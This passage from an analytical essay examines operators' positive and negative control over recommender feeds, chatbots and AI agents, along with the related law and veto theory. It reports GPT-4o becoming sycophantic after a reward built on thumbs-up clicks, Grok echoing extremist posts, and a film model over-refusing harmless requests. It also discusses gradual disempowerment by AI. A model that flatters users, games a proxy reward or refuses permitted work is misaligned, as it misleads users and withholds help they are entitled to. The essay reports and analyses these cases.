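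They scored each ranking by pairing every film that had the topic with every film that didn't, and calculating the share of pairs in which the film with the topic ranked higher. The score is 1 if all the films with the topic come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 in the score means the average film with the topic moved one place, so the largest possible move from a random order is 25 places. The table gives the results in places.

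| Ranking method and topics | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all topics | up 2.4 | down 1.3 |
| Language model, genres only | up 5.5 | down 3.3 |
| Language model, content warnings only | up 1.6 | down 0.8 |
| Embeddings, all topics | up 3.2 | up 2.4 |
| Language model told which films have the topic | up 6.5 | down 8.4 |

The language model usually moved films in the right direction, for 89 of the 94 topics when asked for more and 76 when asked for less. But the moves were small, and a request to avoid films in which the dog dies had almost no effect. Embeddings failed completely at requests for less, probably because any mention of war, even "does not want to see war movies", makes a profile more similar to the descriptions of war films.

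Asking for more therefore worked better than asking for less, the opposite of what one would expect if blocking were always easier. The last row suggests that this was because the model often lacked information about which films contained the topic. When the researchers added that information, requests for less had the larger effect overall, though not for genres, so blocking again depended on detection. Yet anyone who has this information can use a filter to remove every such film, while the model moved them down by only about eight places, so the filter is clearly better for someone who can't bear to watch a dog die.

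When users asked for more films on a topic, the system showed more of them but became slightly worse at choosing among them. The researchers also tracked the film each user actually watched next. When that film belonged to the requested topic, it fell 3.4 places among the 50 films on that topic. They consider this drop small, but it is larger than the average gain from asking.

The model's safety training, which the developer uses to block harmful output, also blocked some harmless requests about films. The model often refused or misread requests, especially those for more films involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics, so the researchers excluded 53 content warnings from the main results.

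These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Larger current models surely know more about films and would probably do better. Other weaknesses that Wang and colleagues list may persist: words are ambiguous, a slight rephrasing can change the results, and when a request fails it is hard to tell whether the model misunderstood it or ranked badly. A user also needs a long sentence to say roughly what an engineer can set with "diversity=0.8". SteerEval's results on rephrasing are more encouraging. Adding a fixed sentence, adding one written by a language model and rewriting the whole profile all worked on average, and rewriting worked best.

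### Feeds that people can describe

Large platforms have begun to offer such controls. On 10 December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows people the Reels topics it predicts they like and lets them ask for more or less of each (AFP, *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*, 2025). In *CLEAR* (2026), Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues describe the system behind it and report tests by Meta, their employer.

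Instagram uses a language model to infer each user's interests from recent activity. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. Their most common reason for rejecting one was that they had watched such videos without being interested, which is hard to tell from viewing records. If a user adds an interest, Instagram searches for matching videos, raises their scores and may reserve places near the top for them. Users can thus use written requests to trigger the same kinds of boosts and reserved slots that X's engineers have.

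On the day people added interests, the average user got at least one matching video for 79.6% of them. A separate AI judge rated 87.2% of a sample of matches as on topic. In a randomised test, removing all the special treatment reduced same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points, so the ordinary recommender alone would have matched nearly half of new interests. The search for extra videos accounted for 13.7 points of the loss, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7, although removing them in a different order might have changed these shares.

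People were more likely to "like" videos that matched their stated interests than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but they also skipped these videos more often and watched them for less time. A platform that ranks by viewing time would therefore have some reason to discount what its users ask for.

Instagram also tracks how much of a requested topic a user has recently seen and promotes it less when they have seen a lot, because promoting every match can flood the feed. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users make a similar adjustment themselves. They would see a log of their past instructions, with "up" and "down" buttons beside each one to use if the feed had reacted too weakly or too strongly.

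Other features limit how long an instruction lasts. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can ask for more or less of something in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that the request changes their feed for three days, and that others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. YouTube lets some American users describe a separate custom feed, which expires after 30 days without use. These limits contain the effects of a badly worded request, but make the features less suitable for lasting goals, such as avoiding gambling.

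Many people find it hard to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that users often overlook gaps and borderline cases in their descriptions. In an online study on Bluesky, participants significantly preferred feeds based on a guided interview to those based on their own unaided descriptions. Asking users better questions, rather than building better rankings, may therefore restore some of the missing control.

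Independent evidence on the large platforms' features is scarce. The TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues tested buttons, not written requests. In *Curating your Feed*, Gauthier (2026) registered a randomised trial that teaches young American Instagram users to use two of its built-in curation tools and measures their well-being and political attitudes about six weeks later. The trial, due to run until the end of 2027, could show whether control over placement gives people any control over downstream results.

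### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

The developer of a chatbot can change how it answers every user with a single update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat (2025). The updated model instead flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

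OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This made a thumbs-up a proxy for a good answer, much as Facebook had made comments a proxy for good conversation. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

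OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery, but none of the company's launch checks tested for it. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company later wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong tests have to support them.

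Stopping the behaviour was much quicker than working out how to specify a better one. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew it had a problem, and that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, as an emergency measure to reduce the flattery. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the remedies OpenAI promised also strengthen negative control. It said it would test for flattery and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It had no comparable remedy for choosing the right reward signals, which it called "a difficult question".

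### Grok follows its instructions

At xAI, the written instructions themselves caused the overshoot. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, the company told its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments on X and invoking Hitler.

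xAI blamed another change. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it dated the change to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when it updated the code that supplies Grok's account on X. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces its statement that outdated code was active for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The fault, xAI said, was independent of the underlying language model.

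The instructions that xAI identified described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder reports that they also led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI as attributing their presence to an "unintended action". The deliberate change a few days earlier, which had given Grok a similar instruction, could also have contributed.

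If xAI's account is right, Grok failed because it followed instructions. xAI had wanted "helpful and truthful responses", but a bot that matches the tone of whatever it answers will reply to an extremist in an extremist tone. Elon Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A bot that follows instructions readily gives its operator more positive control, but it may give the same control to anyone else whose text it reads.

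xAI could stop the behaviour quickly too. It paused Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code and rebuilt the system. The same ease of editing had caused the trouble, since a few lines of text changed Grok's public behaviour without any retraining.

Both companies could change their chatbots a great deal, but neither kept the change to what it intended. The two cases are well known because they went wrong, so they don't show how often such changes succeed. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

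### Preventing harm and promoting good

The flattery got through partly because the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole field of alignment has this bias. Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls work that prevents harm "negative alignment". It uses "positive alignment" to mean building systems that actively help people to flourish, in ways people choose for themselves, while remaining safe.

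Laukkonen and colleagues concede that prevention has worked well in some respects. Early language models refused almost no harmful requests, while later ones refuse more than 97%. But a model can pass every safety test and still flatter people or make them dependent on it. Developers who ban such faults one at a time sometimes act only after the harm is done, and the list of possible harms grows as AI systems act more independently. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that training a model towards good conduct might prevent many faults that nobody had thought to ban. They draw an analogy with psychology, where work on well-being has also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is a reason to try the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works on language models, and tests for good outcomes are only beginning to appear.

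Laukkonen and colleagues use "positive" to describe whether a result benefits people, whereas positive control concerns whether the operator can get what it orders. An operator with excellent positive control could order effective propaganda. Laukkonen and colleagues put "controllability", which includes making a system do what its user wants, under negative alignment.

Their paper also contains much of the case for putting prevention first. People can agree that a model shouldn't help build a bomb without agreeing on what a good life is, and it is easier to test whether the model refuses than whether it helps people live well. A developer that promotes its own idea of flourishing may become paternalistic, nudging people towards values they never chose. And if developers can't yet get a model to follow simple intentions, they are unlikely to succeed with something as complex as flourishing.

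The GPT-4o episode adds a practical reason. OpenAI could test a new personality on users at an acceptable risk only because it could withdraw that personality within days. A developer with a reliable way to stop bad behaviour can reasonably make more attempts at good behaviour, if the harm is reversible. The rollback restored the old model but could not undo what people had done on impulse with the new one's encouragement.

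## Which kind of control does the law demand?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot voluntarily, but legislators have begun to require operators to be able to control their systems. Each duty they impose requires one of the two kinds of control. An operator needs negative control to obey an order to take a post down, and positive control to obey an order to show a public broadcaster's programmes to more people. Legislators have mostly asked for negative control.

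### Duties to block or stop

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for an illegal one if it did not know about it, or if, on learning of it, it "acts expeditiously to remove or to disable access" to it. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. The Act thus relies on platforms being able to remove a post that somebody has pointed out. It does not require them to keep out all illegal content, which would mean finding every such post, a much harder task.

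Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer "at least one option" that is "not based on profiling", such as a chronological feed. Meta had such feeds, but the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that people struggled to find them and that the apps kept returning to the profiled version. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easy for Dutch users and to keep it when they reopened the app. Meta could already switch profiling off, so the dispute was about how easily it let users do so.

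Article 35 of the Act comes closer to requiring results. The largest platforms must reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections, and may have to adapt their recommenders to do so. The aim is still to reduce something bad, and the platform chooses how. Article 48 provides for crisis protocols under which platforms would display official information prominently, as in the evacuation notice example, but these protocols are voluntary.

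For decision systems, the main provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that decide about benefits or credit. The people overseeing such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In a yes-or-no decision, the power to reverse a refusal also gives positive control, but halting the system does not help a new applicant.

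Article 14 guarantees that a person can overrule the system, but people often fail to notice when they should. Article 15 comes closer to positive control by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it sets no general figure. Nobody can yet report on compliance with either article, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

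### Duties to bring something about

European prominence rules grew out of television, where a channel's place in the programme guide affects how many people find it. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows but does not require member states to ensure the "appropriate prominence" of services of general interest. The United Kingdom's Media Act 2024 requires the main smart-TV and streaming-stick interfaces to give appropriate prominence to public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer.

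These duties are modest because the operator of a television interface does not have to predict anything about viewers or make anyone open an app. It can put the app in the first row of the home screen, much as X can put a prompt at the top of its feed.

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty requires television interfaces to make programmes of particular public value easy to find, but for social networks and search engines it mainly forbids discrimination against journalistic content. A platform can comply with that ban without giving journalism any particular share of the feed.

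China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require much more. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the government's line. Article 11 requires them to set up procedures for manual intervention and to actively present such content in prominent places, including home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. A provider can therefore meet much of the duty by having staff choose items for those places, even if its recommender would not have chosen them.

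The Chinese rules also contain negative duties. Providers must stop the spread of illegal information, must not design algorithms that lead users into addiction, and must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Outsiders can hardly judge whether providers comply with the promotional duties, because the public register describes each algorithm only in general terms. A provider could fill its home page with approved news and leave the rest of the feed much as it was.

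### California's ban on personalised feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976, imposes a negative duty that applies to the ranking itself. According to *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), platforms may not give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The Act counts a feed as addictive if it selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, whether or not anyone becomes addicted. Search results are exempt, and so are posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see.

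For now, the ban applies only where the platform actually knows that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also follow the state attorney general's rules for assessing age. They must let parents limit a child's time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day. The Act does not prescribe what minors should see instead.

Google, Meta and TikTok argued that these provisions violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice, a trade association, had already challenged the whole Act with little success. In the appeal in that case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect what users have shown they like. Each company therefore had to bring evidence about its own feed.

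Both sides relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The majority treated platforms as speakers when they remove or demote posts under their own content standards. In a footnote, it left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused on 5 August 2026 to suspend the provisions. He distinguished two parts of each company's system. The first removes or demotes posts that break the company's written standards. The second uses a model to rank the remaining posts by the user's predicted reactions, as X does. The companies said the two parts were inseparable, but Davila found that SB 976 restricts only the ranking and leaves the companies free to moderate as before.

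Davila then asked what each part expresses. A company that bans hate speech conveys that it thinks hate speech is bad. According to the companies, a personalised feed conveys that they think the user will find its contents interesting. Davila did not accept this as the companies' own message, because they decide only to show whatever will interest the user, and the model predicts what that is. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A user who gets a series of cat videos, for example, learns nothing about what the company's management thinks of cats.

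The companies pointed out that people build these systems and choose their goals. Davila replied that telling a system to maximise engagement is not an expressive act, however many employees take part in it. He also distinguished the Supreme Court's cases on compelled speech, since SB 976 does not force any message on a platform. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Later cases protected a utility from having to put a third party's views in its billing envelopes, and parade organisers from having to include a group whose message they did not want to convey.

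The companies also argued on behalf of young users, who have a right to receive information. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything on the platforms. That is true, but YouTube alone hosts 20 billion videos, and a teenager cannot search for something without knowing it exists.

The operator that Davila describes has something like negative control alone, because it decides what to keep out and leaves the rest to a model. But his ruling is not evidence that the companies have lost positive control, because he considered what their feeds express, not what the companies could make them do. When TikTok's staff "heated" a video, they chose what to recommend themselves. On Davila's reasoning, that choice would probably have a better claim to protection than one the model made. A company that argues that it cannot control what its feed recommends may therefore weaken its own free-speech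 defence.

### Objections and the appeal

In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), Clay Calvert objects that Davila made protection depend on moral judgement. He asks why deciding that content is bad should count as expression when deciding that it will interest someone does not. A newspaper editor prints many stories only because readers will like them. Davila could reply that the editor has read the stories, while nobody at the platform has looked at most of the videos it recommends. The disagreement is about whether someone who chooses a rule has also chosen what the rule selects.

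Calvert also argues that real feeds mix the two kinds of decision, and quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Moody* that judgements about unwelcome content "show up in" the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Davila answers that some moderation in a feed does not make all of it expressive. X, which did not take part in the case, fits his two stages less neatly, because it filters posts both before and after ranking, and its ranking score includes how likely a user is to report a post.

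Mike Masnick is harsher in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). He complains that Davila based his ruling on a question the Supreme Court had expressly set aside, and on a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the issue without resolving it. The complaint has some merit, since *Moody* doesn't settle the matter for either California or the platforms, but Davila still had to decide the case. The claim at the end of the article's full headline, that recommending speech is not protected, is somewhat too broad, because the ruling concerns recommendations based on data about the user, not ones that staff pick by hand.

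Law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, sided with the platforms on appeal. They argue that the First Amendment also protects judgements about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation", as MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports. This argument is strongest for a feed that somebody arranged as a whole. It is weaker for a feed like X's, where a model scores each post separately, although X later spaces out similar posts and posts by the same author.

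The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supported California in court, welcomed the ruling. EPIC (2026) describes adding engagement-maximising features as a "content-agnostic" choice that was profitable for the companies and bad for users. If the choice has nothing to do with content, a law against it is easier to defend as regulation of a product. The companies' own evidence gives some support to EPIC's claim, since each company described its ranking as a prediction of what a particular user would value.

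The companies appealed, and by 21 August Davila had also refused to block the provisions during the appeal. He found that the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September they asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Court To Block Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reports. California urged the appeals court in October to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*, and the appeal was then still pending. Davila's August decision is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

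### Why legislators mostly ask for blocking

One possible reason is that negative duties are easier to verify. A single screenshot can prove a breach, although proving that a platform has complied with a ban is much harder. To be 95% confident that forbidden videos fill fewer than one in a million places, an inspector would have to check about three million randomly chosen places and find no forbidden videos.

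Some positive duties are easier to check than that. Suppose a law required that public-service news fill at least 5% of all places in a platform's feeds. If the platform just met this quota, a random sample of 10,000 places would contain about 500 such items, with a standard deviation of about 22. Finding only 400 would be strong evidence of a breach. The inspector would not need a sample of millions, but would need the platform's data and an agreed list of what counts as public-service news.

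| Duty | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|
| Remove a reported illegal post | Whether the post is still up, and for how long |
| Offer a feed without profiling | Whether the option exists and lasts |
| Provide a stop button | Whether it halts the system safely |
| Give a broadcaster's app prominence | Where the app appears on the screen |
| Spread "positive energy" | Little, without a definition |

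Specific duties are therefore easier to check than vague ones, whether they are positive or negative. This is why legislators more readily require an option, a button or a place on a screen than a healthier public debate.

Free speech is a better explanation in the United States, where a law that made a social network promote chosen viewpoints would meet the same objection as Florida's newspaper law. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in 1997, when it upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. Negative duties can face the same objection. One of the laws at issue in *Moody*, from Texas, restricted platforms' freedom to remove posts because of their viewpoint. It was a ban in form, but it would have made platforms carry posts they did not want. Legislators who want to regulate feeds without dictating content have good reason to restrict the data that the ranking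 uses, as California did.

This explains less about Europe, where prominence rules for television are well established. But extending those rules from a row of apps to a personalised feed would involve the state in deciding which news each person sees. China's provisions show how a government can use that power, which may be reason enough for European legislators not to extend the rules.

There is little evidence that legislators doubt operators' ability to deliver results. The prominence rules cover only placement, but a democratic legislature would hardly require people to watch, learn or feel anything even if every platform could make them do so. California's legislature found that platforms had "addictive features", so it evidently believed that operators strongly influence young people's behaviour. It took a tool away from operators because it distrusted how they used it.

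## How much power does an operator with only a veto have?

A stop button gives its holder a veto, which is the power to refuse what a system does but not to choose what it does instead. An operator that can only accept or reject new versions of its recommender is in much the same position. Political scientists have studied this position for decades, because voters and presidents can often reject proposals they cannot write themselves.

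### Keeping proposals off the agenda

Agenda power is the ability to influence what a legislature votes on, when and how. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins divide it into negative rights to delay or veto bills and positive rights to propose bills and hurry them to a vote. They study the majority party in the US House of Representatives, whose committee chairs can refuse to hold hearings and whose Speaker can delay a bill, so many bills die without a vote.

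Cox and McCubbins count a veto as real power because it lets party leaders set the direction of policy change, even if they can't tell members how to vote. Suppose opinion in the House centres on 0, and two existing policies stand at −6 (left) and +6 (right). If both come to a vote, the House moves both to 0. If a left-leaning majority party blocks only the vote on the left-wing policy, that policy stays at −6 and the other moves to 0, so the average is −3. Every change that passes moves policy left, although the leaders never had to win a vote against the centre.

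But the party in this example cannot move either policy to the left of 0, and nothing changes unless somebody proposes a change. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins call negative agenda power "unconditional" because the majority party uses it however much its members disagree, whereas its success in changing policies depends on their unity. Members who disagree limit each other's right to propose, which strengthens everyone's veto. Similarly, a company whose safety, advertising and growth teams can each stop a launch could find it easier to keep its feed as it is than to change it.

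A veto gives an operator the most power when there are many varied proposals. Suppose an operator wants a setting of about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposals fall randomly and evenly across the scale. Each proposal has a one in ten chance of falling between 3.5 and 4.5, so the chance of at least one among 20 doing so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An operator that can wait can therefore get nearly what it wants by rejecting everything else. But if all the proposals lie between 8 and 10, a veto can't get it a setting near 4, however long it waits.

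### What a proposer can get past a veto

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer can extract. In their main model, officials propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, called the reversion point.

A simple version has one proposer, who wants 10, and one veto holder, who wants 4. Both care only about how far the result is from what they want. If the reversion point is 0, a refusal leaves the veto holder 4 points from what it wants, so it will accept anything up to 8, which is 4 points away on the other side. The proposer knows this and proposes 8. In general, if the veto holder wants *v* and the reversion point *r* is lower, it accepts anything up to 2*v* − *r*.

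| Reversion point | Highest proposal the veto holder accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −2 | 10 | 10 |
| −4 | 12 | 10 |

With the reversion point at 0, the veto reduces the result from 10 to 8, but the veto holder is no better off than if it had refused. If the two sides swapped roles, the former veto holder could propose 4 and get it, because the other side prefers 4 to 0. If refusing would lead to a worse result, with the reversion point at −4, the veto holder would accept up to 12. The proposer would then get the 10 it wants, and the veto would have no effect.

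Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve spending on a new one. They also suggest a test in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit based on the district's finances in 1916. Districts with a low limit faced drastic cuts if the vote failed, so the model predicts that they would end up spending more. The 1978 paper reports no results from this test.

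The model covers a single proposal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make new proposals after each vote. They prove that she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, under a condition that holds when policies can differ in many ways. A lone veto holder is better protected, because it can refuse any change to an outcome it likes less. A launch committee that decides by majority may lack this protection, since different majorities can approve successive changes.

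### Operators that review what AI agents propose

Some recommender teams have begun to work in a way that resembles the model. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrite parts of YouTube's ranking model. One agent proposes changes and tests them on past data, and another chooses which to try on live users. People supply the initial research idea and review the final measurements. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers.

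The agents also change the target that the ranking model is trained to optimize. One of them added a signal of whether a user is actively engaging with content, and the new target did better than the one people had designed. But the agents' instructions include a list, written by people, of the measurements that matter to the company, in order of importance. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. YouTube's engineers have delegated the design of the target, but the company still decides how to judge it.

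Engineers have a similar role at DASHEN, a gaming community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed evaluations of changes that AI agents proposed and programmed for two of the app's feeds. Engineers decide which changes to test on users, and human reviewers decide which of those to launch for everyone. A change that scores well still fails if it worsens a protected measurement too much, a rule that Zhang and colleagues compare to a veto.

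These engineers have more than a veto, however, because they also define the objective and the protected measurements, whereas the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model could not choose what the officials wanted. A more serious weakness is that the engineers mostly see candidates that have already done well on the chosen measurements. If a change harms users in a way that no measurement records, the engineers have no reason to refuse it.

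*AgentX* (2026) describes another such system in commercial use. The paper predicts that some engineers will work with the agents and others will improve the agents themselves, which would move human influence even further from individual changes.

### When going back becomes expensive

For an operator, the reversion point is usually the previous version of the system. Suppose that version is still at 0 in the example, but switching back to it is itself as bad for the operator as two more points of distance from its ideal. The operator will then accept anything up to 10, so its veto already has no effect.

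Such costs grow as people come to depend on the system. Other software starts to rely on the new version, the old model becomes out of date, and the people who understood it leave. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace staff with AI often save money quickly but lose the human skills that make complex systems governable. Fewer junior jobs also mean fewer future experts. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering chatbot quickly because the company had replaced the previous version only days earlier. Michigan's unemployment agency had to wait 11 years for a new system after it stopped the automatic fraud findings.

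Even as the loss from refusing every change grows large, the loss from refusing any one may stay small. None of the agents' changes that Wang and colleagues list raised YouTube's site-wide measurement by more than 0.08%, so the company would lose little by refusing any one of them. At DASHEN, the gains in viewing time from nine launches add up to nearly 11%, although Zhang and colleagues caution that this sum is not a measured combined effect. An operator that gave up the agents would also lose later improvements, and might fall behind rivals that kept theirs.

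The operator can also raise its reversion point. In the table, raising it from 0 to 2 lowers the result from 8 to 6, even if the operator never refuses anything. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned that budget rules making every programme start again from zero could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would approve almost any defence budget to avoid having none. A stop button has the same weakness if pressing it leaves a benefits office unable to decide claims. The office can press the button sooner if its staff have practised a manual procedure.

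### A proposer without aims

The analogy is limited mainly because the proposals need not come from someone whose aims conflict with the operator's. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer wants a large budget, knows the largest one voters will accept, and proposes it. A new version of a recommender may come from engineers who want what the operator wants, or from an automated search with no preferences about the feed. The model also assumes that outcomes are certain and differ along a single scale, whereas a new version changes many things at once and nobody knows all its effects.

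Optimisation can still produce a result like the model's without any scheming. Suppose an operator lets each new version raise complaints by up to 0.1% over the last one, and the changes that add the most viewing time tend to raise them by the full 0.1%. After 50 launches, complaints will be about 5% higher, even though every launch passed the test.

Zhang and colleagues found a related danger, which they call the "KEEP ratchet", in their own system, AutoLR. When a change scores well enough in testing on past data, AutoLR adopts it as the baseline for later experiments. The system did not correct for random variation, so one lucky run could make a useless or harmful change part of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how often this happened. Their engineers still decided what reached users. An operator can guard against both problems by regularly comparing the current version with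 a much older one.

### Who sets the direction?

If an operator mostly rejects proposed changes, the feed's direction has to come from the proposals themselves. The feed's owners are the most likely source of that direction because they choose the objective that engineers or agents use to judge each change. They can also intervene directly, as when Twitter's engineers multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts. But an objective such as more viewing time does not determine whether people watch cooking videos or arguments.

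Advertisers influence which objective is profitable. They can take their money elsewhere if they dislike what appears beside their ads, but they have little say over how the feed ranks ordinary posts.

The people who make content are literally proposers, since a feed can show only what somebody has posted. But they respond to the ranking, so their proposals partly reflect the owner's objective. Users affect the result through what they click and whom they follow. They have great influence collectively but very little individually, and they choose from what the feed has already shown them.

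The result may therefore be something nobody chose, like the Polish party's turn to negative posts after Facebook began to reward comments. Facebook's owners could have changed the reward, so they had more control than anyone else, but they may not have wanted the negativity. Chin and colleagues add that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. A feed may reliably earn money for its owners even though its users can't get it to show them what they want.

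### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea of an undirected process to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and officials, and culture spreads through people. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving people even if no AI system tries to seize power.

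Losses of human influence in one area can worsen losses in another. Companies that depend less on workers might use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and a culture full of AI-made material might persuade people to hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be irreversible.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort the values in the teams' work, the distortion spreads because the teams are more productive, even though each team still includes a person.

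An operator can keep a formal veto after it has stopped being useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a loss of influence permanent only if people also have no realistic way to get it back. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. By that standard, an operator may still be in control after delegating a thousand decisions, but it is not in control if the consequences of using its veto would always be unacceptable.

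*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, accepts much of the mechanism but expects a different result. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Owners, executives and officials would therefore keep their power while most other people lost theirs. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

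This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers most people little comfort. It also holds only if ownership continues to bring real influence. British tax officials still collect revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch does not decide how to spend it. However, English kings lost that power through open conflict, including a civil war, so they almost certainly noticed they were losing it.

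In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that would probably arise. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the trend could stop or reverse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

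Both replies are plausible while people can refuse the system without serious hardship. But if they come to depend on it more over the same years, they may understand the problem better just as it becomes harder to act on. Whether understanding or dependence grows faster is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a video feed, which people can live without, and a benefits system, which many cannot.

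### "Lost control" as an excuse

The opposing view is that owners still have strong positive power, and that talk of lost control lets them avoid responsibility for how they use it. If "the algorithm" promoted something harmful, no particular person seems responsible. The lists of objectives in the YouTube agents' instructions support this view, since somebody had to decide their order. Facebook's handling of comments on vaccine posts also supports it, since the company had a remedy and chose not to use it.

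Jedlička criticises accounts in which technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. This is a more general reason to be suspicious of an operator that describes a ranking as something that just happened, because that description leaves out the decision to use the technology.

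Jedlička also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Claims of lost control could become true in a similar way. Managers who believe that nobody can steer a feed will not pay for the research, staff or older versions that would help them steer it.

An operator's excuse that it lacks control can be partly true, because control over where content appears does not prove control over what readers think or feel. Companies also have reasons to overstate their influence to advertisers, who pay for it, and to understate it to regulators, who punish its misuse. An operator's statements about its control are therefore weaker evidence than what it has sold, tested or declined to change.

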